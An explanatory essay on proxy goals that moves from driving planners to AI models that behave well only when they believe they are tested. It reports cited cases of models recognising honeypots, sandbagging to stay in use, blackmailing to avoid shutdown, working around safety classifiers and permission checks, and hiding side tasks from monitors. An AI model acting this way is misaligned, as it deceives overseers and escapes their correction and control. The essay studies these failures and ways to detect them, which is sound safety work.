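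This is possible in open-loop tests because drivers rarely change speed abruptly, so a car's current motion predicts most of its path. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and the driver brakes to a stop over three seconds. A planner that assumes constant speed will be wrong by 2 m after one second, 8 m after two and 18 m after three, or about 9.3 m on average. If this happens in 1 scene out of 100, it adds 0.09 m to the planner's average error. That is about a quarter of what SparseDrive gained from local tuning in Singapore, so a planner could ignore every pedestrian and still look competitive.

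The paper attributes this partly to the imbalance of the nuScenes data. Adding cities would help only if they had many more scenes where the driver had to respond to something, since a planner can rely on the car's momentum in both Boston and Singapore. A small drop in open-loop performance between two cities may therefore mean that the planner hardly used the scene in either.

Closed-loop tests are more informative, because the policy's own actions determine its speed. A policy that keeps its current speed will hit a stopped car, and once it has stopped it may never start again. Giving the planner a false speed reading, like switching on the brake light by hand, breaks a correlation that no natural variation breaks. Developers can then check whether the plan still responds to obstacles.

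### Behaving well when tested

With language models, developers' testing can create a proxy of this kind. "Behave well" and "behave well when tested" call for the same behaviour in every situation that the model recognises as a test. They differ only when the model believes that nobody is checking or that misbehaviour would succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI system could succeed in acting against its developers. Testing a model in a real situation of this kind would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

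Developers instead use *honeypots*, staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. A honeypot doesn't separate the goal from the proxy if the model can tell that it is staged. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of the scenarios in an audit, the audit will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. The developers would need about 600 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and they would still underestimate the true rate twentyfold.

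A model could learn this proxy without any plan to deceive, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. It only needs to detect features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and to have been corrected in training mainly when those features were present. More tests can't show which objective it learned, for the same reason that watching the courier in the first town couldn't reveal a bonus for crossing the square.

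### How often models recognise tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same language model with different safeguards) reports that researchers examining the model's internal activations found signs of test awareness that it didn't put into words. Anthropic also says that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside the environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic's automated audit may have missed problems because it had little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together, so the incidents don't show that the model had recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved better in them.

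*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes figures from the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts from the automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

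These figures don't show that the models behaved worse when they believed a situation was real. Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed the model's behaviour. The important property is *evaluation invariance*, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Measuring this requires changing the model's belief while keeping the task the same.

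Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), describes a small experiment of this kind in a honeypot environment where models could take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
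|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's behaviour clearly depended on the line. But the experiment covered only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case the model was following what it took to be the user's wishes.

Another comparison in the same post is harder to explain that way. On peralice's honeypot benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit unintended flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the model had improved less than the honeypot results suggested.

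A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's model Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark mentioned Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions, and it deliberately underperformed to stay in use.

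Written reasoning may also become a less reliable sign of what a model has noticed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well one can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

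Developers who find bad behaviour in a honeypot can train the model on similar scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the benefit of such training extends. In earlier Anthropic research, models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The 2026 study trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various datasets and measured how often the model misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

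| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

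Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots improved honeypot scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later models with broader training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

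Training on the advice data generalised better. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they look quite different from the honeypots. Of the models compared, the one trained on this data scored best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in an older version of Anthropic's audit.

Variety doesn't fully explain this result, because the quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour in the honeypots rose from about 1% to 19%. A separate experiment isolates variety better. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but varied the accompanying instructions and added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. Scores on the honeypots improved slightly faster during training than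 they did without these changes, and the difference was statistically significant.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned about AI characters from ordinary text, including science fiction. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on the AI's name, a spurious feature that developers can easily vary.

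There is also evidence that training against tests can generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that improved a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark kept out of training and in audits with longer conversations. Optimising for several benchmarks may have made narrow solutions less effective, and these failures are better understood than the one Kutasov and colleagues studied.

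Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. None of these results directly tests the proxy "behave well when tested", because the separate audits and held-out benchmarks are tests too. The results show that better behaviour can carry over from one kind of test to another, but a model that recognised every test could get the same scores.

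### Can developers create the missing situation?

One reply is to design a counterexample that doesn't occur naturally. This works well when developers can name the proxy and control the feature it depends on, as with the brake light. An algorithm that searches for high-regret situations could find the counterexample for them, but only if its simulator can produce it. For a language model, the counterexample has to be a situation that developers are checking but the model believes they aren't.

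Such situations are hard to build because they have to offer an unusual opportunity for harm, and a convenient password or a compromising email can suggest to the model that it is being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites reviewers who were uncertain whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals and noted that honeypots are less informative when models can recognise them as artificial. Making the scenarios more extreme to cover more dangerous cases could therefore make them less useful as tests. It could also teach the model to associate strange scenarios with being watched.

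Another proposal is to have the system notice that its training data fit more than one goal and ask a person which one was intended. Researchers call this *concept extrapolation*. In CoinRun, for example, a system could learn both "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" from the original levels. Given an unlabelled picture of a level with the coin in the middle, it would find that the two goals require different moves, and a single answer from a person would tell it which goal was intended. De Haan and colleagues question the expert in much the same way.

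The approach could save a lot of labelling, since people need to judge only the cases where the candidate goals disagree. But it works only if the system includes the intended goal among its candidates and someone finds an input on which the candidates disagree. For example, a driver who watches the road and one who watches the brake light agree in nearly every recorded frame, so to find a disagreement the system would have to look at the moments when braking starts.

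Asking the model how it should behave when unobserved doesn't help much with the proxy about tests. It should clearly behave well, and a model that pursues the proxy can easily say so. Training on the answer only rewards the model for answering well while someone is checking.

Broader training is more promising, because it doesn't require developers to identify the proxy. If training rewards good behaviour in chats, programming tasks, stories and advice, a rule that depends on recognising every kind of test may become harder to learn than behaving well. The sidewalk robots may have stopped repeating routes for a similar reason. But nobody has shown that this holds for language models, and a more capable model may learn the more complicated rule easily.

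Developers can also intervene on a model's belief that it is being tested. *Activation steering* adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activations while it works, which could suppress its representation of being in a test. If its behaviour then gets worse, the good behaviour depended on that representation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering was more effective than complicated methods. Steering comes close to removing only the proxy, but the pattern may also affect other things, such as general caution, so developers need to compare its effects with those of equally strong patterns unrelated to testing.

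Developers can also monitor real use, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested than a staged scenario does. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. But monitoring can miss cases, and in some of Anthropic's tests Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model at carrying out a hidden side task without being caught.
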